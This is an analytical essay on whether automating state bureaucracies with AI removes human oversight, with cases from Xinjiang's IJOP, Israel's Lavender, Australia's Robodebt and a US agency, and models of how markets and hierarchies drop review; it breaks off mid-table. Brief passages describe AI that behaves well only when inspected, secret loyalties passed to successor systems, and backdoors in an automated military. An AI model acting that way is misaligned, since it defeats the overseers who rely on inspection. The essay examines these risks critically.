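American retailers have already partly done this. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples, and shop managers were expected to carry out the plan.

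The model is about firms, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list reasons why decisions might stay local: machines do worse on rare situations with little past data, distance causes delays, and laws may require a person to decide. They expect the share of such cases to shrink as AI improves. But rare situations such as a mutiny or a bank run matter more to a ruler than to a retail chain.

Autocrats also have worse data, partly because of their own repression. A study of Chinese censorship, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), found that AI became less accurate at censoring where there had been more censorship and repression. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so the AI has less to learn from. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people reveal what they really want, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

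Officials also distort data, suppressing reports of trouble when leaders demand stability and exaggerating threats when leaders demand vigilance. Replacing them with sensors and software would remove that distortion, which strengthens the case for replacement. But citizens could still hide information by leaving their phones at home and speaking in code.

### An AI that nobody can punish

Rulers control officials by promoting them, paying them and making them afraid. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that bureaucracies depend on these incentives, because holding someone accountable means rewarding or punishing them, which works only on someone who responds. An AI has no career, family or savings to lose. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that legal sanctions likewise neither motivate nor deter an autonomous AI. He also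 argues that a machine's loyalty is not real loyalty, and that authoritarian states are as exposed as democratic ones to a power they can't hold to account.

A ruler could answer that he punishes people only to make them obey, so if an AI obeys without fear, he loses nothing by being unable to frighten it. When it does go wrong, he can retrain every copy at once, whereas no purge has corrected all of a ruler's officials at once.

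Retraining an AI can take the place of punishment for faults that someone has noticed. But fear of punishment also makes officials behave better when no one is checking. Retraining changes an AI only in ways that its developers know to aim for, so an AI that behaves well only under inspection could go uncorrected. The inability to punish an AI is therefore a strong objection to using it if it is misaligned, but a weak one if it is reliably obedient.

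Punishing officials also gives the public someone to blame. In February 2020, after widespread anger over the first covid outbreak, China's leadership replaced the party chiefs of Hubei province and its capital, Wuhan. A ruler who has boasted that his own AI runs the province has no governor to dismiss. He could sack the engineers or blame the supplier, but the public may blame him for choosing them.

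### The people who run the AI

In 1380 the Hongwu emperor of China's Ming dynasty abolished the post of chief minister so that he could hold all executive power himself. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how secretaries then gained much of the chief minister's former power. No emperor could read every document from the provinces, so the secretaries read them and attached proposed replies. Only the emperor could approve a reply, in red ink, or replace it with his own, but he nearly always approved because rejecting a fluent draft meant starting the work over. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who had started as messengers gained power by deciding which reports the emperor saw first.

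Niu argues that AI systems that choose documents, summarise them and draft replies occupy the same position. The ruler would take part in every decision but have only nominal oversight. Power would pass to whoever controls the system's instructions and sources, or to the system itself.

Running the state through AI could also make a coup easier to organise. If a plot needs 50 officers and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.5%. If three engineers could carry out the coup by altering the software that directs the police, that chance would be about 73%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions from insiders and cyberattack as ways to take over an automated military. Forethought adds that a developer could build AI with a secret loyalty and have it pass that loyalty on to the systems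 it helps to design. This would be hardest to detect if the developer had much better AI than the inspectors.

A ruler may worry about who controls an automated system even without fearing a coup. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, although the national government had approved the codes to control disease.

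Rulers have long protected themselves from coups by dividing power between rival armies and police forces, and they could divide control of AI in the same way. One supplier might run the police systems and another the army's, with a third auditing both. Forethought recommends buying from several independent suppliers to protect democracies, but this would protect an autocrat too. It would also cost more and reduce the central coordination that made AI attractive. Smaller states may not have this option because they depend on foreign suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) notes that such dependence weakens a government's control, and that governments find it hard to take work back once AI has replaced their human experts.

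### Jobs that buy support

State jobs give people a reason to want the ruler to stay in power. In Kuwait, most employed citizens work for the government. A ruler who replaced them with software would save on salaries but leave many educated people unemployed and resentful. Veitch similarly warns about citizens whom AI leaves redundant and disaffected.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have had to treat people tolerably because they needed their labour, taxes and military service. A state with another source of income can pay the elites and soldiers whose loyalty it wants. If AI made a state rich without much human work, its ruler could pay former officials a pension. A pension may secure less loyalty than a job because it brings no status or colleagues, though the ruler can take away either the pension or the job.

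A ruler can keep paying officials while handing their decisions to AI. Suppose a million officials cost $20 billion a year and AI could do their work for $2 billion. Replacing them would save $18 billion. Keeping them and adding AI would cost $2 billion more than now, a modest price for faster and more obedient decisions without angering a million families. The need for support therefore gives rulers good reason to keep officials on the payroll, but little reason to let them keep checking decisions.

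### The calibration dilemma

A system that predicts who is a threat will catch more real opponents if it flags people on weaker evidence, but it will also flag many more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue that better AI will not remove it, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials manipulate the data. Rulers therefore swing between tightening and loosening controls, as China did when it abruptly dropped its zero-covid restrictions in December 2022.

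When threats are rare, even an accurate screening system produces mostly false alerts. If a system screens a million people, ten of whom are threats, and judges 99% of both groups correctly, it will catch nearly all ten threats but also flag about 10,000 other people. Only about one alert in 1,000 will be correct.

The ruler can let the system act on every alert, which would harm 10,000 innocent people, or he can have people check each alert first. At half an hour per alert, the checks would take 5,000 hours, or 2.5 years of one person's work. Ten reviewers would need about three months, and a real plotter might act before they finished. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as a trade-off over autonomy, because full automation multiplies errors and human checks bring back the bottleneck that the AI was meant to remove.

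The same sums for China's 1.4 billion people show how far the burden depends on accuracy:

| Checking false alerts at half an hour each | 1% of innocent people flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A million people, once | 10,000 alerts, 2.5 staff-years | 100 alerts, about six working days |
| 1.4 billion people, once | 14 million alerts, 3,500 staff-years | 140,000 alerts, 35 staff-years |
| 1.4 billion people, every day | about 1.3 million full-time staff | about 13,000 full-time staff |

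China has around two million police officers, so 1.3 million full-time checkers would be a huge commitment, though not an impossible one. The system would need fewer if it flagged many of the same people each day. If nine in ten alerts were for people whom reviewers had recently cleared, 130,000 staff could do the work.

As the right-hand column shows, cutting false alerts a hundredfold changes the arithmetic of rare events a great deal. This partly answers Anastasopoulos and Lian, who write that no amount of processing power can change it. But a ruler can't easily find out whether he has a system that accurate. To measure its error rate, he would need to know who is a threat, and people in a police state take care to hide that.

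A ruler could also save staff by cutting the time spent on each alert. At one minute each, 43,000 people instead of 1.3 million could check the alerts from a daily scan of 1.4 billion people, but they would mostly be approving names.

Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the files, either. The police officer in the earlier example, who fears blame for a wrong override, obeys the alerts when more than about 1% of them are right. He ignores them all when only one in 1,000 is right. The better system raises that share to about 9%, so he obeys them all, and it still isn't worth his while to open the file.

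### Which checks a state can afford

False alerts harm a ruler only if the public hears of them. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These administrations may have made fewer mistakes or been better at hiding them, and the data cannot show which. People who don't know that others share their grievance are less likely to protest, so an autocrat who controls the press can tolerate more errors than an elected government.

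The ruler still has a selfish reason to check some alerts. If detaining an innocent person takes four hours of police time, acting on 14 million false alerts would use 28,000 staff-years, eight times as much as reading the alerts first. A check that works saves the state labour when people have to carry out the decision.

Checking alerts takes even less time when the police start from a list of suspects. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, and much less reliable for finding suspects among millions. If 1,000 people on a list of 10,000 are threats, a system that is 99% accurate produces 990 correct alerts and 90 false ones. Reviewers can read these in 540 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for the alerts from a search for ten threats among a million people.

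A state can afford human checks when it screens few people, screens them only occasionally, or makes decisions that already need an officer's time. Checks become very expensive when it screens everyone continuously for something rare, and they are too slow to help when it has to act within minutes. They are easiest to drop when software both makes the decision and carries it out, for instance by deleting a post, freezing a bank account or refusing a train ticket. Such a decision, if wrong, does the state almost no harm until the same mistake has affected enough people.

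## Automated decisions by state agencies in democracies and autocracies

Every state agency is a hierarchy, but only some answer to rulers whom voters can remove. If hierarchy alone makes officials stop checking AI systems, they should stop in democracies as well as autocracies, whereas if autocracy is the cause, democratic agencies should mostly keep their checks. A few well-documented cases allow a rough comparison. In each, officials might have stopped checking because of orders from above, the cost of review or fear of blame, or because no one outside the agency could see what they were doing.

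### Six systems under six governments

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, four in democracies and two in autocracies. They gathered press investigations, audits, procurement notices, official statements and leaked material on each system, mostly in July and August 2025. They traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its present state, and noted features that helped the people in charge repress others or escape control themselves.

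| System | Country and type of regime | Purpose | What the study reports about checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, liberal democracy | Read car number plates for police, businesses and residents | Police must log a reason for each search, but often log vague ones |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Identify suspects in public places | Officers have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
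| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Detect welfare fraud in Amsterdam | The city abandoned it after bias audits |
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Mark suspected militants in Gaza | Analysts reportedly skipped the required review |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | China, closed autocracy | Flag people in Xinjiang for investigation | Little public information |
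| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Recognise faces on the Moscow metro | The law exempts police and security services from limits on biometric data |

Sania and colleagues found similar features in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected strong differences. One of these features is what they call weak user compliance, where a rule requires human oversight but the people using the system ignore it. They conclude that the type of regime does not determine whether a system escapes control.

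The study's direct examples of ignored rules, Lavender and Flock Safety, both come from democracies. It found much less about safeguards in the Chinese and Russian systems, so it can't establish whether officials there ignored a check or never had one. Bernard (2026) notices the same pattern in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, where symbolic safeguards are more of a concern in the American and Israeli systems. One possible reason is that democracies more often require a check by law, so officials who don't want one keep it for show.

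The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. Six cases can't represent all government AI, and the study relied on public sources in English about systems that governments prefer to keep secret. It looked for features that help authoritarian practices and left features that restrain those practices for later work. It also recorded whether a feature was present, not how serious it was, so a police officer who types a vague reason for a search and an analyst who approves a bombing in seconds both count as weak compliance.

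Because of those choices, the study is stronger evidence that democratic agencies neglect checks than that they are as bad as autocratic agencies in this respect. Its cases differ in what happened afterwards. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six that officials have formally shut down. Amsterdam had tested it in a pilot, found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and compared it with the existing method, which performed better. The British vans also had an independent evaluation, but their use has grown.

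### How an alert became a detention in Xinjiang

About half the people of Xinjiang, in north-west China, are Uyghurs or members of other mostly Muslim groups. From late 2016, police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine data from checkpoints, cameras, phones, petrol stations, electricity meters and home visits. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that sent officials alerts and hired a security company to reverse-engineer it. The organisation's 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, explains how the system worked.

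Much of the system seemed to run on simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, it prompted an official to investigate. It also flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad "too long" or carried a phone registered to someone else.

IJOP had a person in the loop, because it sent each alert to an official's phone as a task and detained nobody itself. If an alert was about unusual electricity use, the official had to find out the reason, choose it from a menu that included new appliances, renovation and "no explanation", and say whether the police should investigate further. Officials then considered the person's behaviour and other information, and sent some people to camps for "political education". Prosecutors and courts apparently took no part, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve an arrest.

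Orders from above left the reviewer little to decide. Xinjiang's party chief, Chen Quanguo, told officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), leaked documents from 2017 instruct officials to make arrests in almost any circumstances unless they can rule out suspicion. Under that rule a reviewer has to establish innocence, and few people can prove that a phone call was harmless.

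Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. Officials detained one woman because the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a predictive policing system, had flagged four calls she received from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. The list gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the detentions, and it contains no allegations of violence by any of those people.

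ICIJ also obtained a secret bulletin on what officials did with the people IJOP flagged during one week in June 2017. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the full breakdown for southern Xinjiang, although it gives the period as six days and ICIJ gives it as seven.

| What happened to the people IJOP flagged | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Officials sent them to camps | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Police detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 2.9% |
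| Officials put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Officials were "temporarily unable" to detain them | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| The figures do not account for them | 419 | 1.7% |
| Total | 24,412 | 100% |

Excluding the people they could not yet detain, officials locked up 87% of those the system flagged. They cleared fewer than one person in 50, even assuming they cleared everyone missing from the breakdown. The obstacles the bulletin discusses were mostly practical. Some people had died but others were still using their identity cards, some people could not be found, and some students and government officials were "difficult to handle".

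A high approval rate proves little by itself, but IJOP flagged ordinary behaviour, and its reviewers had orders to detain anyone they could not clear. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that IJOP substitutes AI for human judgment. It might be more accurate to say that the party had already removed human judgment before IJOP supplied the names. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication", but Mulvenon and other experts who examined them judged them authentic.

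Saving labour can't explain why the check was so weak, because the authorities had sent 200,000 officials since 2014 to visit and watch households in the region. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. Human Rights Watch reports that failure could be dangerous, especially for ethnic minority officials, because the authorities detained officials they suspected of disloyalty in the same campaign.

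An official who worked with IJOP told Human Rights Watch in mid-2019 that each locality had arrest quotas, which led officers to detain people for arguing with neighbours, drinking or being lazy, and to call them extremists. The official said that when IJOP was new, the village committee and police took away anyone an official marked as suspicious. Later, officials rarely marked people this way. If the system had lost track of a man, they visited him and asked whether he had been working in his fields and had gone nowhere. When he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine.

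The official explained that nobody could finish so many tasks while taking them all seriously, and that colleagues were tired, resentful or troubled by conscience. Their reviews were nominal in both periods, first sending people to camps and later clearing people, both on little evidence. The case also provides an example of weak user compliance in an autocracy, which Sania and colleagues lack. It suggests that a ruler who automates the flagging of suspects still depends on officials' willingness to look for guilt.

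Officials who openly protected people took a much greater risk. Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, quietly released more than 7,000 detainees and soon lost his position, according to The China Project's *Rare leaked documents detail China's abuse of Muslims in Xinjiang*. The New York Times reported in *The Xinjiang Papers* that he was also jailed. The party expelled him and Gu Wensheng, a county leader in Aksu, in March 2018, according to Tobin's *The "Xinjiang Papers"* (2022). The next month, even the party committee of the regional agriculture department met to study Wang's "political errors". Study materials about his punishment followed in June and were online for the whole region by December.

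Officials in Xinjiang could read about the penalties for overruling an alert, whereas the police officer in the earlier blame calculation had to guess them. The officials seem to have received no comparable warning against detaining innocent people, so their penalties were even more unequal than the 100 to 1 ratio invented for that calculation.

The camp system had largely wound down by late 2019, but shahit.biz's *Life after prison?* (2026) estimates that courts gave prison terms to around half a million people in the mass sentencing that began in 2017. Closing the camps therefore did not mean that anyone independent had reviewed the original suspicions.

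### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Lavender, a system developed by the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200, marks people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whom the army may then bomb. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, cites unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

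Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes a passage reporting that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the target lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Common Dreams reports that the same officer said the checks had been more careful at first.

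Checking for a man's name or voice would catch some of Lavender's errors, because the militant groups' armed wings do not include women, but it would miss men marked because they shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. According to Ynet, the army had approved wide use of Lavender after officers checked a random sample and concluded that it was right 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong.

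At 20 seconds each, reading the whole list takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, a little over nine years of one person's work or about a month for 100 analysts. If those longer checks caught half the errors, the army would spend ten hours of analysts' time for each wrongly marked person it spared. The half-hour and the share caught are assumptions, and properly verifying a target may take far longer. Still, an army at war can supply nine years of staff time. A month's delay was probably harder to accept, since Ynet quotes an intelligence officer saying that superiors were always pressing for more targets.

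The Israeli army disputes the account. In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives to attack. It also says that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law and the army's own directives (quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*).

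Both accounts could be partly true, because the army describes what analysts must do and the officers describe what they did. The officers are unnamed, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully assess such claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders. But several officers told +972 similar stories, and The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence source who had earlier told Middle East Eye that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all". Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) adds that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. Review was therefore probably nominal in the early months of the war, though the 20 seconds is one officer's estimate, not an average.

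The published accounts emphasise pressure to produce targets more than punishment of officers who rejected one. In this respect Lavender is closer to the software company with a goal for accepted code than to Xinjiang, although its consequences were far worse than the company's. Sania and colleagues report that the army has allegedly stopped using the system, partly because of international pressure, but they could not confirm this.

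### Australia's automated welfare debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented cases of a democratic government removing a human check, although it used only data matching and division, not AI in the current sense. Much of the record comes from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, which reported in July 2023.

Australians on welfare report their income every fortnight. The welfare department compared those reports with the yearly income that employers reported to the tax office and found hundreds of thousands of mismatches a year. Before Robodebt, its officers had time to investigate about 20,000 of them. An officer contacted the person and could legally require an employer to hand over pay records, so the department usually had evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight before it demanded money back.

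The department began to change this in 2015 and automated the process fully in 2016. Software now divided yearly income over 26 fortnights, and recipients had to explain any difference from what they had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights in which she received benefits. Her yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$500 each time she claimed. If she missed the letter, or couldn't find payslips that were several years old, the software calculated a debt as if the average were her actual income.

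This shifted the officer's work to the recipient. At its peak the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as officers had previously handled in a year. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, so restoring the old check would have left a shortfall of more than A$1 billion.

Besides cost, there was pressure to please the minister. In late 2014 government lawyers had advised that averaging did not fit social security law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. The Royal Commission concluded that the department's then secretary knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because the minister wanted it and the savings depended on averaging. Her wish to please the minister was apparently enough to keep her silent without any threat of prison.

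External checks took years to work. Tribunal members ruled in individual cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt did not learn of them. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. It later refunded more than A$700 million. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and calculated that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

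As in the example of the invented insurer, the department had treated the harm from its errors as an external cost. The court case made the government pay for much of that harm, but no lawsuit did so for detainees in Xinjiang.

### An American department short of reviewers

At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop for AI tasks "untenable". He said that after cuts to staff and contract support, "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

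Rojas said agents should have minimal privileges and a narrow role. They should run without a person only where the agency manages risk soundly, has analysed its networks and can isolate them, and the agency should then monitor its networks and tools continuously. In effect, he would move people from in the loop to over the loop. That may be reasonable for routine IT work that staff can undo, but much less so for a decision to refuse food aid. Rojas was giving his own view on a panel, and Will does not report which tasks, if any, the department has already handed over to agents.

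Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer of US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop on security grounds. He called the threat from AI real and compared handing over control to giving a child a gun and remaining responsible for the consequences. Phogat was concerned with who would answer for the damage, whereas Rojas was concerned with how many reviewers his agency could afford.

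Budget cuts can make Phogat's position hard to maintain, even for managers who agree with it. If a department loses a third of its reviewers while its AI agents take twice as many actions, each remaining reviewer has three times as many actions to check. After the government cut staff, a manager concluded that people should be taken out of decisions. Nobody at the conference mentioned an order to do this, and Rojas had no deadline like the one the UAE set its ministers.

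### What autocracy adds to hierarchy

The four cases differ in which pressures the evidence supports.

| Case | Orders from above | Cost | Blame | Lack of outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJOP, Xinjiang | Strong: quotas and orders to detain | Weak: the state added officials | Strong: leniency could end in prison | Nearly total |
| Lavender, Gaza | Strong: demand for more targets | Weak in money, stronger in time | Little evidence | Strong, but journalists reported it during the war |
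| Robodebt, Australia | Moderate: ministers wanted savings | Strong | Moderate: officials avoided unwelcome advice | Partial: tribunals ruled but nobody published the rulings |
| US Agriculture Department | None reported | Strong | None reported | Weak: the official spoke in public |

Hierarchical pressure appears in both democracies and autocracies. An Australian department and the Israeli army each weakened a check because it would have delayed a result their superiors wanted. This supports the main conclusion of Sania and colleagues, and it means that elections alone don't ensure that people keep reviewing automated decisions.

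Autocracy seems to make more difference to what happens to people who object. In Xinjiang, leaders jailed an official for releasing detainees and made other officials study his case. In Australia, officials who kept quiet were protecting their careers, and the people who received the letters could complain to newspapers, go to a tribunal and eventually sue. Those routes ended the scheme, though only after it had run for more than four years. The people on the Aksu list had no lawyer and no trial, and outsiders know about them only because someone leaked a spreadsheet.

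Lavender is harder to classify. Israel holds competitive elections, but Palestinians in Gaza can't vote in them and have little practical access to Israeli courts. If Lavender counts as a democratic case, a democracy failed to protect a check on the deadliest decisions in the comparison. If cases are instead classified by whether the people affected can punish the government, Lavender belongs nearer to IJOP, and the remaining democratic cases involve money and IT work. The second classification seems better, because democracy restrains officials through people who can vote, sue and be heard. It would also predict weak checks in democracies on decisions about migrants, prisoners and foreigners under surveillance.

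The comparison can't show how often either kind of regime stops having people check automated decisions. Journalists and investigators write about failures, which they can find more easily in countries where they are free to ask questions. There would be no leak from a Chinese city whose officials read every file carefully, but there might also be none from a Russian agency whose officials had stopped reading them.

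### When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic

States can also pressure the firms that supply their AI. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The company did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved. The department wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It denied planning either use, but argued that a contractor should not decide what the military may lawfully do.

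In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept those terms, and the company refused. President Donald Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth's department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department and said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force.

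Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. Anthropic therefore remained barred from new Defense Department contracts, although the California ruling allowed other agencies to use its models.

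The orders in this dispute came from the top of a state hierarchy and had little to do with cost. The dispute does not show that the military removed a person from any decision to use force. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the department wrote that rule and can rewrite it. Anthropic's terms added a limit that the department could not change alone. That is a reason to value them, although no voter chose Anthropic and a company under more financial strain might have given way.

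Competition also weakened Anthropic's position, since the department had another supplier ready the same day. But Anthropic could refuse a government in public, take it to court and win at least a temporary order, whereas the company that built IJOP belongs to the Chinese state.

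## Whether markets or command hierarchies remove oversight faster

Markets and hierarchies compare differently depending on whether "faster" refers to how soon anyone first lets an AI system decide without a person (onset), how quickly other organisations follow (spread), or how much harm a wrong decision does when nobody checks it (stakes). Programmers switched off approval for their coding agents early and in large numbers, but they could undo most of what the agents did. The Israeli officers who reportedly approved Lavender's targets after a glance made far fewer decisions, but a wrong one could kill people.

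### Onset depends on how many people can decide

Suppose 50 insurers each have an independent 5% chance of dropping human review in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 92%. Now suppose a single ministry handles every claim in the country and also has a 5% chance of dropping review. Review is likely to be dropped first at one of the insurers, even though their managers are no more careless than the minister, because 50 of them can make that decision.

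A state can also give many people that choice. China often lets selected cities try a policy before the rest of the country, so each mayor faces the same choice as one insurer. In a market, few people may have the choice if every firm needs the same regulator's permission or buys its AI from the same supplier. The 50 decisions are then not independent, and the 92% is too high.

### How review disappears from a market

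If firms without human review hold a share *x* of a market and their annual growth rate is higher than other firms' by *s*, the odds *x* / (1 − *x*) grow as e^(*st*), where *t* is the time in years. The odds are 1/9 at 10% of the market and 9 at 90%, an 81-fold increase, so going from 10% to 90% takes ln 81 / *s* years, or about 4.4 / *s*. That is about 22 years if *s* is 0.2 and about 9 years if it is 0.5.

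Even 0.2 is a big advantage, since it means that firms without review grow by about 25% a year while the rest grow by 5%. A claims processor that can undercut its rivals by a fifth might grow that fast. A mortgage bank that saves $2 on a loan worth thousands would probably grow at most one percentage point faster, and at that rate the shift to firms without review would take about 440 years. Dan Hendrycks may be right that selection favours firms that hand decisions to AI, but the effect could be too slow to matter for most kinds of decision.

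Firms can also copy each other, which is much quicker than waiting for the careful ones to shrink. Suppose that firms with review drop it at a yearly rate of *c* times the share of the market that has already done so. The odds then grow as e^((*s* + *c*)*t*). If *s* is 0.2 and *c* is 1, the share without review goes from 10% to 90% in less than four years. With *c* at 1, once half the market has dropped review, about 40% of the remaining firms would follow within a year.

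Investors can also speed up the change by funding a firm's growth years before it makes a profit. Falling AI prices speed it up too, because they make the reviewer's wage a larger part of the total cost, which raises *s*. A supplier can move many customers at once by changing a default setting, as Anthropic did with its coding agent.

### How far an order reaches

An order from above typically has little effect until agencies have prepared for it, and then the share of unreviewed decisions jumps. The size of the jump is the target times the share of it that agencies meet times the share of their conversions in which people stop deciding. Suppose a government orders agencies to convert half of its services to AI within two years, as the UAE has. If agencies meet 60% of the target, and half of what they convert is a renamed chatbot or an agent that only assists an official, people have stopped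 deciding in 15% of services.

The table compares this order with a market in which 1% of decisions go unreviewed at the start. All the rates are invented.

| Years until this share of decisions has no human review | 15% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, faster growth only (*s* = 0.2) | 14 | 23 | 34 |
| Market, faster growth only (*s* = 0.5) | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Market, faster growth and copying (*s* = 0.2, *c* = 1) | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
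| Order for half of services in two years | 2 | Needs a new order | Needs a new order |

A ruler's order removes oversight much faster than a market in which firms without oversight simply outgrow the others. It is only slightly faster than a market in which firms copy each other, and removal under the order then stops, because an agency that keeps its reviewers doesn't lose work to one that has dismissed them. The ruler can restart the process by setting a higher target, and each order removes more oversight if he can tell which agencies have only pretended to dismiss their reviewers.

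Organisations mix competition and command. Officials copy one another, as dozens of Chinese local governments did when they installed DeepSeek's models within weeks, and firms also issue orders, as at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted output to double. The jump can also be far larger than 15% where one agency runs the whole system, as it was when Australia's welfare department automated its debt letters.

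### When the safety driver left the taxi

Driverless taxis do the same job in the United States and China, which allows a comparison. A safety driver who sits in the car, watches the road and can take over provides full human oversight. For-profit companies run the taxis in both countries, so the comparison is between companies that answer to investors and American regulators and companies that answer to investors and the Chinese state, rather than between a market and a command economy.

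Companies began offering the public rides without a human driver earlier in the United States than in China. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, and Cruise began charging for them in San Francisco in 2022. In August 2022 the Chinese technology company Baidu (2022) announced China's first permits for paid rides with no operator in either front seat, limited to daytime and to parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. According to AutoFutures' *Baidu Granted China's First-Ever Permits for Commercial Fully Driverless Ride-Hailing Services* (2022), Baidu had to earn the permits by testing first with an operator in the driver's seat, then with one in the passenger seat, and finally with none.

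The largest Chinese cities took longer. In February 2025 the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Expands Its Unmanned Driving Fleet! Up to Five Passengers Per Ride* advertised a new WeRide taxi where safety rules still reserved the driver's seat for an operator. Shanghai got its first fully driverless paid service in July 2025, nearly three years after Wuhan, according to the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) of Pony.ai, which runs the service. By then Waymo was operating in several American cities, and by November 2026 it served 13 or 15 areas, depending on the report.

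Fleet sizes don't show who spread the technology faster. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February 2026. That month, *Major autonomous driving players surpass 1,000-unit robotaxi fleet* (Wang, 2026) reported 1,159 for Pony.ai and 1,023 for WeRide, but WeRide's fleet is spread over many countries, and neither figure separates cars with a safety driver from those without.

Forecasts for China allow a rough test of the model. *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, cites an estimate of 500,000 driverless taxis by 2030 and 1.9 million by 2035. Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, puts the number of taxis and ride-hailing cars in China at over 10 million. If the total stays near 10 million, the driverless share would rise from 5% in 2030 to 19% in 2035, which makes the growth rate of the odds about 0.3 a year. At that rate, going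 from 10% to 90% would take about 15 years.

Growth before 2030 would have to be much faster. If China has about 5,000 driverless taxis now, which is a guess, the odds must grow at a rate of nearly 1.2 a year to reach 500,000 by 2030, which means the fleet would roughly triple each year. Profits can't pay for that, so investors are funding faster growth than a difference in profits would produce. Pony.ai lost $45.4 million on revenue of $36.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, but it could keep adding cars because it had raised more than $800 million by listing its shares in Hong Kong.

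The obvious reason to remove a robotaxi's safety driver is cost. Gasgoo's *Has the Robotaxi Math Finally Been Solved?* reports that WeRide broke even on each of its cars in Abu Dhabi by removing safety drivers. The UAE is an autocracy, but the same commercial reason would apply in Arizona.

### How many cars one remote worker covers

Driverless taxi companies still employ people to help the cars remotely. Pony.ai has told investors how many cars each remote worker covers, and presents a higher number as a saving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives that company's figures, but the two companies count different things.

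| Company and date | Cars per person | What the figure counts |
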